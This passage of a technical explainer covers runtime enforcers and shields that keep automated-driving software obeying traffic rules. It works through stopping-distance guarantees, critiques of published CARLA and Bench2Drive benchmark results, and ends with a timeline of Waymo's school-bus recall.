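If the car starts in *S* and the enforcer allows only such commands, the car will be in *S* at the next check, where another such command exists. By induction, this continues for the whole drive. Mehdipour and colleagues call a set in which control can keep the car this way a control invariant set. They also describe its counterpart, inevitable collision states, from which every possible path ends in a collision, though the collision may come well after the car enters the state.

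For a stop line, a car at distance *d* from the line and speed *v* is in *S* if it can still stop in time, so *d* must be at least *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the strongest braking available. Braking at *a* for a time *T* moves the car *vT* − *aT*²/2 meters closer to the line and shortens its braking distance by the same amount. A car that could stop in time before braking therefore still can afterward, and the condition holds.

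The table shows this for a car at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s². The enforcer checks every half second, with no other delay.

| Distance to the line | Commands after which the car can still stop |
|---|---|
| 30 m | All, including accelerating at 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | Keeping its speed or braking |
| 15 m | Braking at 4.3 m/s² or more |
| 12.1 m | Full braking only |
| 10 m | None |

M4PC's stop-sign rule starts to apply in the last row. Between 12.1 and 10 meters, M4PC would still let any command through, although none can stop the car in time. At 10 meters, M4PC finds a command that its rule permits, but that command leads past the sign. Requiring at least one command to satisfy all the active rules therefore isn't enough for a lasting guarantee. The stop-sign rule also has to start early enough, at a distance based on the stopping-distance calculation.

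A traffic light needs a larger set of states because it can change. While the light is green, the car must never be in the dilemma zone, in case the light turns yellow. With a delay *δ* and a yellow phase of *Y* seconds, there is no such zone if the stopping distance is at most *vY*, the distance the car covers during the yellow, which means

*v* ≤ 2*a*(*Y* − *δ*)

With a three-second yellow and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the highest speed at which the guarantee holds is 156 km/h if the car can brake at 8 m/s² and 78 km/h if it can brake at 4 m/s². On ice, where braking may reach only 1 m/s², the limit is 19 km/h. A faster car must slow down before it reaches the zone, even though the light is still green. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the enforcer is allowed to brake hard. An enforcer limited to a comfortable 3 m/s² can guarantee compliance only up to about 58 km/h.

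### Shields computed in advance

A shield is an enforcer whose permitted commands are calculated before the drive. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues described their use with learning systems in 2018. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) explains the method as a game between the car and its environment. The environment makes a move, such as another car accelerating, and the car responds with a command. The car loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

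A computer solves the game by working backward from the unsafe states. Suppose a car must not pass a line while the light is red. Distance is in cells and speed is in cells per step. At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one before it moves.

A car at the line with a speed of 2 is lost, because it can slow only to 1, which still takes it past the line. A car one cell away with a speed of 3 is also lost, because it can slow only to 2. A car two cells away with a speed of 3 can slow to 2 and end exactly at the line, which breaks no rule. But the computer has already marked a car at the line with a speed of 2 as lost, so it marks this state as lost too. A car three cells away with a speed of 3 is safe, because it can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop at the line.

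Once no more states are lost, the remaining states form the set *S*. The shield permits every command that keeps the car in *S* and replaces the others. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call this strategy maximally permissive because it allows every command that any winning strategy allows. The guarantee has no time limit if the model is correct.

Delay makes the game harder to solve. If the shield's information is three steps old, it has the pedestrian's position at that time and the commands the car has executed or queued since, but not the pedestrian's current position. It has to choose a command that is safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues reduce the computation by solving the game for short delays first and discarding the states that are already lost.

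Their shields also choose corrections differently from M4PC, which sends the nearest permitted command. One version picks the command that keeps the car the most steps away from an unsafe state, averaged over all the states the car might be in. The researchers call this number of steps robustness, but it is different from the STL margin. Another version favors states that would remain safe under the longest delay. The first version interfered almost as rarely as the second and took less computation.

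Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the step-counting shields in CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The model used distances up to 100 meters in steps of 2, speeds up to 20 m/s in steps of 1, and a time step of half a second, which gives about 1.1 million states. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. The shields prevented collisions in every situation tested, and they braked earlier when the delay was longer. They also switched on and off several times in a single approach, because the other car usually didn't do the worst thing it could.

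In a second scenario, with pedestrians at a crosswalk, the shield sometimes found no permitted command. In theory, this can't happen to a car that starts in *S*. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute it to rounding, since the car's real position falls between the model's steps. They had tried to compensate by assuming weaker brakes and stronger acceleration than the simulated car had. No pedestrian scenario ended in a violation, but the lasting guarantee failed in those moments.

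The guarantee also depends on how the researchers define "unsafe". The published model for the two cars counts a state as a collision whenever both cars are equally far from the crossing, even if they are 80 meters away. In the pedestrian model, a car moving at 2 m/s or less never counts as unsafe. That model also assumes that a pedestrian moves at most 1 meter per half second, although a running child can move faster.

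These tests covered collisions, but the method also suits traffic lights. With the same steps for distance and speed, a red-light shield needs 51 distances, 21 speeds and 8 light phases (green, six half-second steps of yellow, and red), or 8,568 states. A developer could store the permitted commands for every state in a small table. The permitted speeds would depend heavily on the assumed braking, however. The CARLA model assumed only 2 m/s², which in the earlier formula gives a top speed of 39 km/h for approaching a green light.

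Planning for the worst case can make a car very cautious. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also applies probabilistic shields to automated valet parking, using a model that assigns probabilities to what may happen next. Such a shield can allow a maneuver if the risk is small enough, but its guarantee is then a probability, which is only as accurate as the model of how pedestrians move.

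### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Fail-safe planning, which Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed for automated vehicles, runs the check during the drive and only for the current situation, so it doesn't need a table of every possible state.

In each planning cycle, the software predicts every part of the road that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds, given physical limits and assumptions about which traffic rules they follow. It checks whether the next short section of the policy's plan avoids those areas. It then calculates an emergency maneuver, usually a stop, that starts at the end of that section, and checks it the same way. If both pass, the car drives the section and saves the emergency maneuver. If either fails, the car carries out the maneuver it saved in the previous cycle.

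Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h under a policy that never brakes. The car can brake at 8 m/s², and each cycle lasts half a second. To drive on for another cycle and still be able to stop at the light, the car must be at least 19.0 meters away from it.

| Distance to the line | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| 35.0 m | Drive on and save a new stop |
| 28.1 m | Drive on and save a new stop |
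| 21.1 m | Drive on and save a new stop |
| 14.2 m | No new stop fits, so carry out the saved one |

The saved stop takes 12.1 meters, so the car comes to rest 2.1 meters before the line. The car would stop there even if the planner had crashed or taken too long, because the stop was ready before the car needed it. The saved stop is the permitted command that the lasting guarantee requires.

A command enforcer without access to the plan can use the same idea. Before passing on a command, it calculates where the car would be at the next check and whether full braking from there would still stop it before the line. M4PC could use this check for its stop-sign and red-light rules without losing its black-box design, though it would need a model of the car's brakes.

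Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. A car in a junction needs a verified way out, and an overtaking car needs a verified gap to return to. The prediction also has to include everything other road users actually do. If the software assumed that nobody would run a red light and a driver does, the saved maneuver may lead to a collision. Even if the car stops correctly, a driver behind can still hit it.

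### EvoPlan's rule shield

EvoPlan, a robot planning system by Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), includes a shield that learns its rules from recorded driving. The researchers treat the recordings as examples of acceptable driving and create bad examples by altering them, for instance by making a car speed, tailgate or run a red light. A search program then looks for an STL formula that the original drives satisfy and the altered ones break, penalizing complicated formulas. It found a rule to stop on red, minimum values for the distance and time to a collision with other vehicles, and speed limits that depend on the lane.

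The shield supervises a driver built on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. About once a second, the model receives the front camera image and outputs one of four commands: accelerate, coast, brake or emergency stop. For each command, the shield predicts the car's motion over five steps and calculates the formula's robustness. The shield rejects the model's command if it would break the formula and a vehicle or pedestrian is close. In its strict setting, the shield then sends the command with the highest robustness instead.

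The shield reduced infractions in CARLA, but it guarantees less than full compliance with traffic law. Nukapotula and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the learned formula, which covers only the kinds of rule represented in the altered drives and the recorded signals. Their list of driving rules does not include stopping at stop signs. In a related experiment on sidewalk robots, removing all altered examples about speed and similar motion limits left only 10 percent of the detection those examples had contributed.

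As described, the shield rejects a command only when another road user is near, so it would let the car run a red light at an empty junction. Red-light infractions did fall sharply in the tests, so the software may apply a wider condition than the one described. A developer should check this in the code.

The command with the highest robustness can still break the rule. If the four commands have robustness values of −3, −2, −1 and −0.5, the shield picks the one at −0.5, which breaks the rule by the least. Nukapotula and colleagues don't prove that a compliant command always exists, which a lasting guarantee would require. A different part of EvoPlan, which rejects a robot's planned path and requests a new one, had this problem in a simulated factory. The robot hit a pedestrian when a dense crowd left no acceptable new path within the time allowed.

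In its other settings, the shield also considers which command the driving model prefers. It selects the command *a* with the highest value of

*ρ*(*a*) + *α* ln(max(0.01, *p*(*a*)))

where *ρ* is the robustness, *p* is the probability that the model gave the command, and *α* sets the weight of that preference. Suppose accelerating has a robustness of −0.2 and a probability of 0.99, while braking has a robustness of 0.5 and a probability of 0.01. With *α* = 0.3, accelerating scores about −0.20 and braking scores −0.88. The shield would reject acceleration and then select it again, unless the code excludes the rejected command.

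Nukapotula and colleagues include the preference because one of their robot policies has a memory of its recent actions, and frequent overrides put it in situations that were not in its training. But only *α* = 0 ensures that the shield picks the command with the highest robustness.

How far ahead the enforcer predicts also matters. If the five steps cover half a second, a car at 50 km/h detects a coming violation only 7 meters from the line, when it is too late to stop. If they cover five seconds, there is plenty of time to stop. The description of the driving test does not give the length of a step, so a buyer should ask for it.

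### The assumptions behind a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind is conditional. If the assumptions hold, the car will not break the rule. Ray points out that shields assume that software can determine the relevant state exactly and that a finite model describes the world. The proof does not show that the assumptions are true, so the developer also needs evidence for them.

An enforcer that intervenes as late as possible leaves no margin, so a small error in its assumptions can cause a serious violation. Suppose it assumes braking of 8 m/s² and lets a car at 50 km/h come within 12.1 meters of the line before braking. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it crosses the line at about 35 km/h. After such a shortfall, the enforcer should start braking earlier on the next approach.

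| Assumption | How it fails | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception detects every light, sign and road user that the rules depend on, and links each light to the correct lane | Glare or a truck hides the light from both the policy and the enforcer, or the enforcer reads another lane's light | Miss rates measured on the cases that the policy gets wrong, separated by distance, weather and time of day |
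| The car can brake at least as hard as the model assumes | Rain, ice, a downhill slope, a heavy load or worn tires | Braking tests of the actual vehicle on each surface and at full load, and a check of road grip during the drive |
| The total delay never exceeds the assumed limit | An overloaded computer, a slow camera frame or slow brakes | The longest measured delay from the light changing to the car slowing down, on the vehicle's own hardware and under full load |
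| The formal rule requires everything that the law requires | A missing exception, a badly chosen number or a formula that accepts an illegal maneuver | Legal review of each rule, and example drives whose correct verdicts lawyers have agreed on in advance |
| Other road users stay within the assumed limits | A child runs into the road faster than the model allows, or a driver runs a red light | Traffic recordings from the area of operation that show how often people exceed the limits, and tests of what the enforcer does when they do |

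## Testing an enforcer and what published tests have found

Any of these assumptions can fail on the road, so a developer also has to measure how often the car breaks the rule while the enforcer is running. The count means little without a comparison, since it may be low only because the car's policy was already good or its routes were easy.

### Three runs of the same route

The basic test runs the same driving policy with and without the enforcer. Both runs need the same model weights, routes, traffic settings and computers. A third run keeps the enforcer but replaces its perception with ground truth from the simulator.

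Suppose a policy runs 20 red lights alone, 18 with the enforcer, and 2 when the enforcer gets ground truth instead of the detector's output. The rule and the correction work, so the developer should improve the detector. If 18 violations remained with ground truth, a better detector would not help, and the fault would lie in the rule, the trigger distance or the braking. Without the ground-truth run, the developer couldn't tell these two cases apart.

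A tester should count violations and delays separately. This means recording whether the car crossed the line at each red light, where it stopped and how hard it braked, as well as whether it stopped needlessly at each green light and how much time it lost. Collisions, blocked cars and routes that ran out of time also need separate counts, because an enforcer can prevent one of these problems by causing another.

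Driving slowly can by itself reduce some violations. To check for this, the tester can add a run without the enforcer, with the policy's speed limit lowered so that the routes take as long as they do with the enforcer. If violations fall just as much, the enforcer's rules contribute little beyond slowing the car. The tester should also make the simulator apply the delays measured on the car's hardware, because a simulator that pauses for slow software makes a slow enforcer look better than it is.

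Testers can run the enforcer in the background while the policy alone controls the car. They can then count from its log how often it would have changed a command when the policy was already keeping the rule. This also works on a real car, and Toledo and colleagues list such a trial of M4PC as future work.

### How many approaches are enough

If a car breaks a rule on a fraction *p* of its approaches, the chance that it completes *n* independent approaches without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a test with no violations, the upper limit on *p* at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*.

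| Approaches without a violation | Highest violation rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A car that meets 50 red lights a day and runs 1 percent of them commits a violation every two days on average, yet it has about a 5 percent chance of completing a test of 300 approaches without one. A single violation in the test would raise the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the car's violation rate from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

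The approaches also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 approaches are ten drives past each of 30 traffic lights, and results at the same light have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, giving the equivalent of about 55 independent approaches, and the limit rises to about 5 percent. Adding new junctions therefore lowers the limit more than repeating drives through the same ones.

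Comparing two rates takes even more data. A tester needs about 2,300 approaches with the enforcer and 2,300 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the enforcer cuts violations from 2 percent of approaches to 1 percent. Testers can find out sooner whether the enforcer helps by choosing scenarios in which the policy usually fails, but the resulting percentages don't apply to ordinary driving.

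### M4PC on three driving systems

Toledo and colleagues tested M4PC on ten CARLA routes in Town 05, which none of the tested models had seen in training or validation. The town has two-lane streets, multi-lane highways and T-junctions. Each system made 50 runs, five on each route.

TCP used only the two stop-sign rules, and Interfuser used rules 1 to 4, which cover traffic lights and obstacles ahead. Pylot used every rule except rule 3. For TCP and Interfuser, the comparison also includes networks trained with T4PC, which penalizes rule violations during training. The "alone" rows for these two systems show versions that had extra training without that penalty.

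The table gives the average driving score and the average number of each kind of incident per route. "True" means M4PC used ground-truth scene graphs, and "sensed" means it built them from camera images.

| System | Driving score | Red light | Stop sign | Hit vehicle | Hit pedestrian | Blocked | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP alone | 76.86 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TCP, T4PC | 78.23 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
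| TCP, M4PC true | 87.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| TCP, M4PC sensed | 79.99 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Interfuser alone | 59.41 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Interfuser, T4PC | 64.05 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Interfuser, M4PC true | 69.74 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Interfuser, M4PC sensed | 60.14 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
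| Pylot alone | 68.96 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pylot, M4PC true | 80.53 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Pylot, M4PC sensed | 75.38 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The best result is for stop signs. Multiplying the averages by 50 gives 55 stop-sign infractions for TCP alone, 6 with true scene graphs and 10 with sensed ones. M4PC therefore kept most of the benefit despite its perception errors. On Pylot, infractions fell from 22 to zero with true graphs but only to 12 with sensed ones.

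M4PC lost almost all of its benefit at red lights when it used sensed graphs instead of true ones. Interfuser committed 21 red-light infractions without M4PC, 2 with M4PC using true graphs, and 21 with M4PC using sensed graphs. The corresponding counts for Pylot were 27, 19 and 26. On Interfuser, the correction clearly works when M4PC receives the right information. Pylot's 19 infractions with true graphs must have a cause other than sensing errors, such as the weak braking that the red-light rule allows.

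These averages are per route, not per approach to a traffic light, which could exaggerate the improvement on Interfuser. With true graphs, M4PC left the car blocked in 13 of 50 runs, and a blocked car meets fewer lights. But blocking can't explain most of the drop from 21 to 2, because the car was not blocked in the other 37 runs.

### Side effects and the comparison with T4PC

When M4PC used sensed graphs, TCP hit 11 vehicles, compared with 5 when it drove alone. Toledo and colleagues attribute the increase to their choice of rules, since TCP's two stop-sign rules do little to prevent collisions, and they suggest adding rules that do. However, TCP hit only 2 vehicles when M4PC used the same two rules with true graphs. Perception errors probably contributed, perhaps by making M4PC stop the car in the wrong place or send it forward at the wrong time. The increase could also be partly chance.

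M4PC reduced Interfuser's collisions even with sensed graphs, from 32 to 27 with vehicles and from 13 to 6 with pedestrians. But the car was blocked in 6 runs, which never happened without M4PC, because M4PC stops for some obstacles that Interfuser alone would push into.

T4PC was much less effective than M4PC at preventing stop-sign infractions. TCP committed 47 with T4PC and 10 with M4PC using sensed graphs. T4PC did better on red lights, where training Interfuser with it cut infractions from 21 to 14, while M4PC with sensed graphs did not reduce them. However, T4PC also raised Interfuser's timeouts from 3 to 9.

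The comparison with T4PC is weak because Toledo and colleagues tested only one network per system, chosen at random from five they had trained. Networks trained the same way can drive differently, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

### A p-value of 0.0504

Toledo and colleagues call the increase in TCP's driving score with true graphs statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.0504, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if M4PC had no effect. The corresponding increase for Pylot has a p-value of 0.0155, which is below the cutoff.

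The difference between p-values of 0.0504 and 0.0499 has no practical importance. More importantly, both are for the driving score with ground truth, which a real car doesn't have. The paper gives no p-value for the sensed version, but the published standard deviations allow a rough check if we treat the 50 runs as independent.

| System | Gain in driving score with sensed graphs | Standard error of the gain |
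|---|---|---|
| TCP | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Interfuser | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Pylot | 6.4 | 5.4 |

A gain usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these gains is close to that. TCP's stop-sign infractions, however, fell by 0.90 per route with a standard error of about 0.18, so the reduction is five times its standard error. This is strong evidence that M4PC prevents stop-sign infractions on these ten routes, but the evidence that it improves driving overall with its own perception is weak.

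Toledo and colleagues also report that sensed graphs cut Pylot's stop-sign infractions by 50 percent, but the figures in their table give 45 percent.

### How the driving score hides a trade

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Suppose the factor for a collision is 0.6. A policy that completes 100 routes, with one collision on each of 20 routes, has an average score of 92. With an enforcer, the car has no collisions but gets stuck after 60 percent of the distance on those 20 routes, so its average score is still 92.

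In this example, the share of routes completed without failure also stays at 80 percent. The enforcer has replaced 20 collisions with 20 blocked cars, but this is visible only when the two are counted separately.

The score can even fall when the car breaks fewer traffic rules. If running a red light multiplies the score by 0.7, a car that runs one light and finishes the route gets 70, while a car that stops at the light but times out after 65 percent of the route gets 65.

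Multiplying the penalties also makes the value of preventing an infraction depend on how many others occur. With the same penalty, going from one red-light infraction to none raises the score from 70 to 100, while going from ten to nine raises it only from 2.8 to 4.0. On a long route with a poor policy, an enforcer can therefore prevent many violations while raising the score only slightly.

### The safety guard on unfamiliar scenes

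Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested their safety guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 CARLA routes averaging 219 meters. The routes form 100 pairs covering 17 types of rare hazard. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other changes them. A policy should do about equally well on both routes if it has learned to handle the hazard, and worse on the changed one if it has memorized familiar scenes.

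The policy, TFv6, drove each route with three different random seeds, which gives 300 runs on familiar scenes and 300 on unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar: driving score | Familiar: success | Unfamiliar: driving score | Unfamiliar: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 alone | 90.2 | 93.3% | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| TFv6 with the guard | 86.7 | 92.3% | 80.0 | 81.3% |

On unfamiliar scenes, success rose by 10.6 percentage points, while the driving score hardly changed. In their abstract, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report the increase in success in relative terms, as 15 percent. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 percent, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 percent.

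If these percentages refer to the 300 unfamiliar runs, the guard reduced pedestrian collisions from 19 to 9, collisions with fixed objects from 45 to 23, and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10. The drop for fixed objects is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop for vehicles could easily be.

The guard's main drawback was delay, with more timeouts and more routes on which the car drove too slowly. The success rate does not fully reflect this, because a route can count as "completed cleanly" even if the car was too slow. With the guard, the car drove too slowly on 92.0 percent of routes, yet 81.3 percent counted as successes. A robotaxi operator would need the actual travel times to judge the delay.

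On familiar scenes, the guard lowered the driving score by 3.5 points and success by one point. The drops were larger on Bench2Drive, where the driving score fell from 94.5 to 89 and the share of failed routes rose from 1.0 to 5.2 percent. An operator whose cars mostly meet familiar situations could therefore have more failed trips, though many may be timeouts rather than crashes.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also use the harmonic mean of driving score and success, which stays close to the lower of the two. On unfamiliar scenes it rose from 74.8 to 80.6, the highest of any learned policy in their comparison. Two policies without the guard, BevAD and BridgeDrive, still had higher driving scores of 82.3 and 81.9. A rule-based driver that receives ground truth from the simulator succeeded on 95.3 percent of the unfamiliar routes, so a car that knows what is around it can handle most of the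 hazards.

### Two gaps in the safety-guard test

The Fail2Drive figures for TFv6 alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and the figures with the guard come from the researchers' own runs. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute every difference to the guard because the model weights are the same. But a different computer, software version or set of random seeds can also change the result of a simulated drive. Such differences probably don't explain the 10.6-point gain in success, but they could explain the half-point gain in driving score or the one-point loss of success on familiar scenes. Running TFv6 without the guard on the same machines would have shown how much of each change came from the guard.

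The other gap concerns red lights. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues begin their paper with the example of a driving agent that runs a red light, and one of the guard's five rules covers this case. But neither the text nor the results tables give a figure for red-light infractions. They tested a hypothesis about collisions, and the results support using the guard to prevent those. A buyer who wants the guard to enforce traffic lights should ask for a separate test.

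The experiment also kept the guard's perception the same throughout and had no run that gave it ground-truth data. The results therefore can't show how many of the remaining failures come from missed hazards and how many from the guard's inability to plan another path.

### REDriver's traffic-light experiment

Sun and colleagues' 2024 tests of REDriver used LGSVL, a different driving simulator. Their three junction scenarios came from an automated search for situations in which Apollo breaks the law. REDriver raised compliance at the double-lined junction from 40 of 100 runs to as many as 99, but it made little difference at the T-junction.

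The experiment covers all of Article 38, which includes green and yellow lights as well as red ones. Much of the improvement came from getting Apollo to move on green instead of hesitating, which cut the average trip through the double-lined junction from 71 to 45 seconds. Sun and colleagues evaluated the article's three parts together, so their pass rates don't show how many red lights the car ran.

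The experiment shows that an enforcer can make a car obey a complicated traffic law without making its trips longer. REDriver succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, but these all used the same scenario and differed only through randomness in the simulator. The result shows that REDriver fixed that scenario, but it does not show that REDriver would succeed at 99 percent of junctions.

Sun and colleagues also tested other articles of the Chinese traffic regulations, and counted a law as enforced if the car complied in more than half of the runs. That is a reasonable test of whether the method has any effect, but a car that breaks a law in 49 of 100 runs isn't ready for the road. For Article 38, they report an average improvement of 55.83 percentage points, but they chose the best of 13 thresholds after the runs, so a developer who has to set one threshold in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

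### ARGUS with sensed and true perception

ARGUS hands control to its own driving program when it detects a hazard. Wang and colleagues tested it on three end-to-end policies, TCP, UniAD and VAD. They used the 220 Bench2Drive routes, which cover 44 kinds of scenario in varied places and weather, and the 20 long routes of a CARLA validation set. They repeated every experiment five times and included runs with ground truth.

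The table gives violations of stop signs and red lights, combined, per kilometer on Bench2Drive.

| Policy | Alone | With ARGUS, sensed | With ARGUS, ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |
| UniAD | 1.51 | 0.20 | 0 |
| VAD | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0 |

The long routes show the same pattern, with no violations for any policy when ARGUS had ground truth. As with M4PC, perception makes a large difference. ARGUS helped UniAD a lot even with its own perception, but TCP's violations fell by only about a fifth. Because the results are per kilometer, we can't tell how many signs and lights the cars approached, so we can't calculate how high the true violation rate might be where none were recorded.

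ARGUS also reduced stalling, which M4PC and the safety guard did not, because its fallback controller can drive around an obstacle. On Bench2Drive, it cut UniAD's stalls from 2.30 to 0.61 per kilometer and collisions from 10.66 to 4.90.

Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it occurred within three seconds before a violation. By this measure, about 64 percent of takeovers were necessary, and ARGUS anticipated about 94 percent of violations. With ground-truth perception, the share of necessary takeovers rose only to 69 percent. Most of the unnecessary takeovers therefore come from how ARGUS predicts and evaluates hazards, and better cameras would not remove them.

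The abstract reports an average improvement of 150.30 percent in driving score, which is misleading because it averages a 53.88 percent improvement on Bench2Drive with a 246.72 percent improvement on the long routes, where scores were close to zero. UniAD's score on those routes more than quadrupled, from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, but no car finished a long route successfully, with or without ARGUS.

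The policies were also weak without an enforcer. UniAD succeeded on 14.1 percent of Bench2Drive routes by itself and 39.6 percent with ARGUS, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report 99.0 percent for TFv6 with no enforcer. A policy that fails most of the time is easier to improve, so these gains may not carry over to a better one.

Wang and colleagues, who did not develop REDriver, also tested it on Apollo. Apollo by itself succeeded on 12.7 percent of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 30.5 percent with REDriver and 36.8 percent with ARGUS. REDriver therefore helped outside the scenarios its developers had used, although the results don't include a separate figure for traffic lights.

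### EvoPlan's rule shield

Nukapotula and colleagues tested EvoPlan's shield on Bench2Drive with the Qwen2.5-VL driver. In its strict setting, which replaces a rejected command with the one that has the highest robustness, the shield reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and the listed infraction total from 20 to 7. Red-light infractions fell by 77 percent. Despite these reductions, the driving score again changed little, rising from 62.96 to 65.61.

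This is one of the few tests that report a large reduction specifically in red-light infractions, but the counts are small enough that a few different outcomes would noticeably change the percentages. The highest driving score came from a setting that gives some weight to the driving model's preference, so a developer who chose by driving score alone would not have picked the strict shield.

### What TrafficSignBench measures

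The CARLA benchmarks count violations wherever they occur along a route. Smirnova and colleagues designed TrafficSignBench, published in September 2026, to create situations in which a particular traffic sign matters. It runs in the MetaDrive simulator and covers 34 signs, each with a program that checks whether the car obeys it. The signs follow Russian traffic rules, which are similar to those in much of Europe.

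The researchers placed the signs on sections of real Moscow streets and arranged 29 types of scenario. To test yielding, they released a line of vehicles on the main road just as the car arrived. To test no-entry signs and banned turns, they gave the car a destination with two possible routes and made the illegal one shorter. The test set has 5,800 scenarios, 200 of each type.

The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so a car fails if it stops forever or breaks the rule to get there. This avoids the main weakness of the driving score, but the rates of compliance and arrival should still be reported separately alongside the combined figure.

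Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners. The eight standard ones, which had no explicit access to the traffic rules, passed 2.9 to 9.0 percent of scenarios. CaRL, a planner trained by trial and error in simulation, had the highest driving score of the eight but passed the smallest share of scenarios. It reached its destination in 73.7 percent of scenarios but usually broke the rule on the way.

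Across these eight planners and a ninth trained on the signs, the correlation between driving score and the share of scenarios passed was −0.20, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the planners identically. Nine planners are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer can't use a high driving score as evidence that a planner obeys signs.

Low scores are partly expected because the planners were never given the meaning of the signs. To test what happens when software supplies the rule, Smirnova and colleagues added constraints to the same planners, such as braking hard before a stop line, without changing the underlying models. These constrained planners work much like runtime enforcers with access to ground truth, although they were built to produce training examples.

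| Planner | Scenarios passed, alone | Scenarios passed, with constraints | Collision rate, alone | Collision rate, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 7.2% | 76.9% | 21.0% | 15.9% |
| PPO | 3.2% | 77.4% | 27.5% | 16.9% |
| CaRL | 2.9% | 80.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| PlanT-2 | 5.9% | 67.3% | 43.3% | 28.5% |

With added rules, the planners obeyed the traffic sign in 94.3 to 98.4 percent of scenarios and collided less often. This is the broadest evidence so far that such rules can make an existing planner obey traffic signs. Most of the constrained planners' failures came from crashing, getting stuck or otherwise not reaching the destination.

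The version of PlanT-2 retrained on rule-following trajectories shows the same pattern. It passed 72.3 percent of scenarios, obeyed the sign but failed to arrive in 24.7 percent, and broke the rule in only 3.4 percent. It broke rules most often where it had to give way, complying about 81 percent of the time at crosswalks and roundabouts.

Smirnova and colleagues also tested whether the retrained planner was using the signs. When they hid each sign's meaning but left the sign in place as an object, the share of scenarios passed fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent in a sample of 580. A developer can run the same test on an enforcer. If hiding the sign's meaning barely changes the result, something other than the rule is making the car comply.

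TrafficSignBench gives the planner the sign information directly, so it doesn't test whether a camera can detect the sign or match it to the right lane. It also doesn't cover traffic-light rules, and most scenarios involve only one rule at a time. An enforcer with conflicting rules could do well on the benchmark and still have no permitted command at a real junction. Developers need scenarios that combine rules to find such conflicts. For example, two of M4PC's rules contradict each other when a car is stopped at a stop sign behind a vehicle that is pulling away.

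## Rule violations by robotaxis on public roads

A simulator records every violation automatically, but on a public road somebody has to notice it first. The best-documented case involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm extended. The case shows how hard it is to establish whether a car obeys a rule and whether a fix has worked. It is not a test of a black-box enforcer, because Waymo's internal design is not public.

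### From the first inquiry to the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on October 17. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA said that Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week and that similar earlier incidents were highly likely.

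Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on.

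The rule about blocking other vehicles therefore wrongly overrode the rule about staying stopped, and Waymo's fix prevents this. The feature had existed before August without causing this behavior, so a change to the prediction software was enough to expose the conflict. Developers should rerun the tests for every rule after any change to the driving system, even if the rules haven't changed.

| Date | Event |
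|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| September 22 | First known violation caused by the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to install a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
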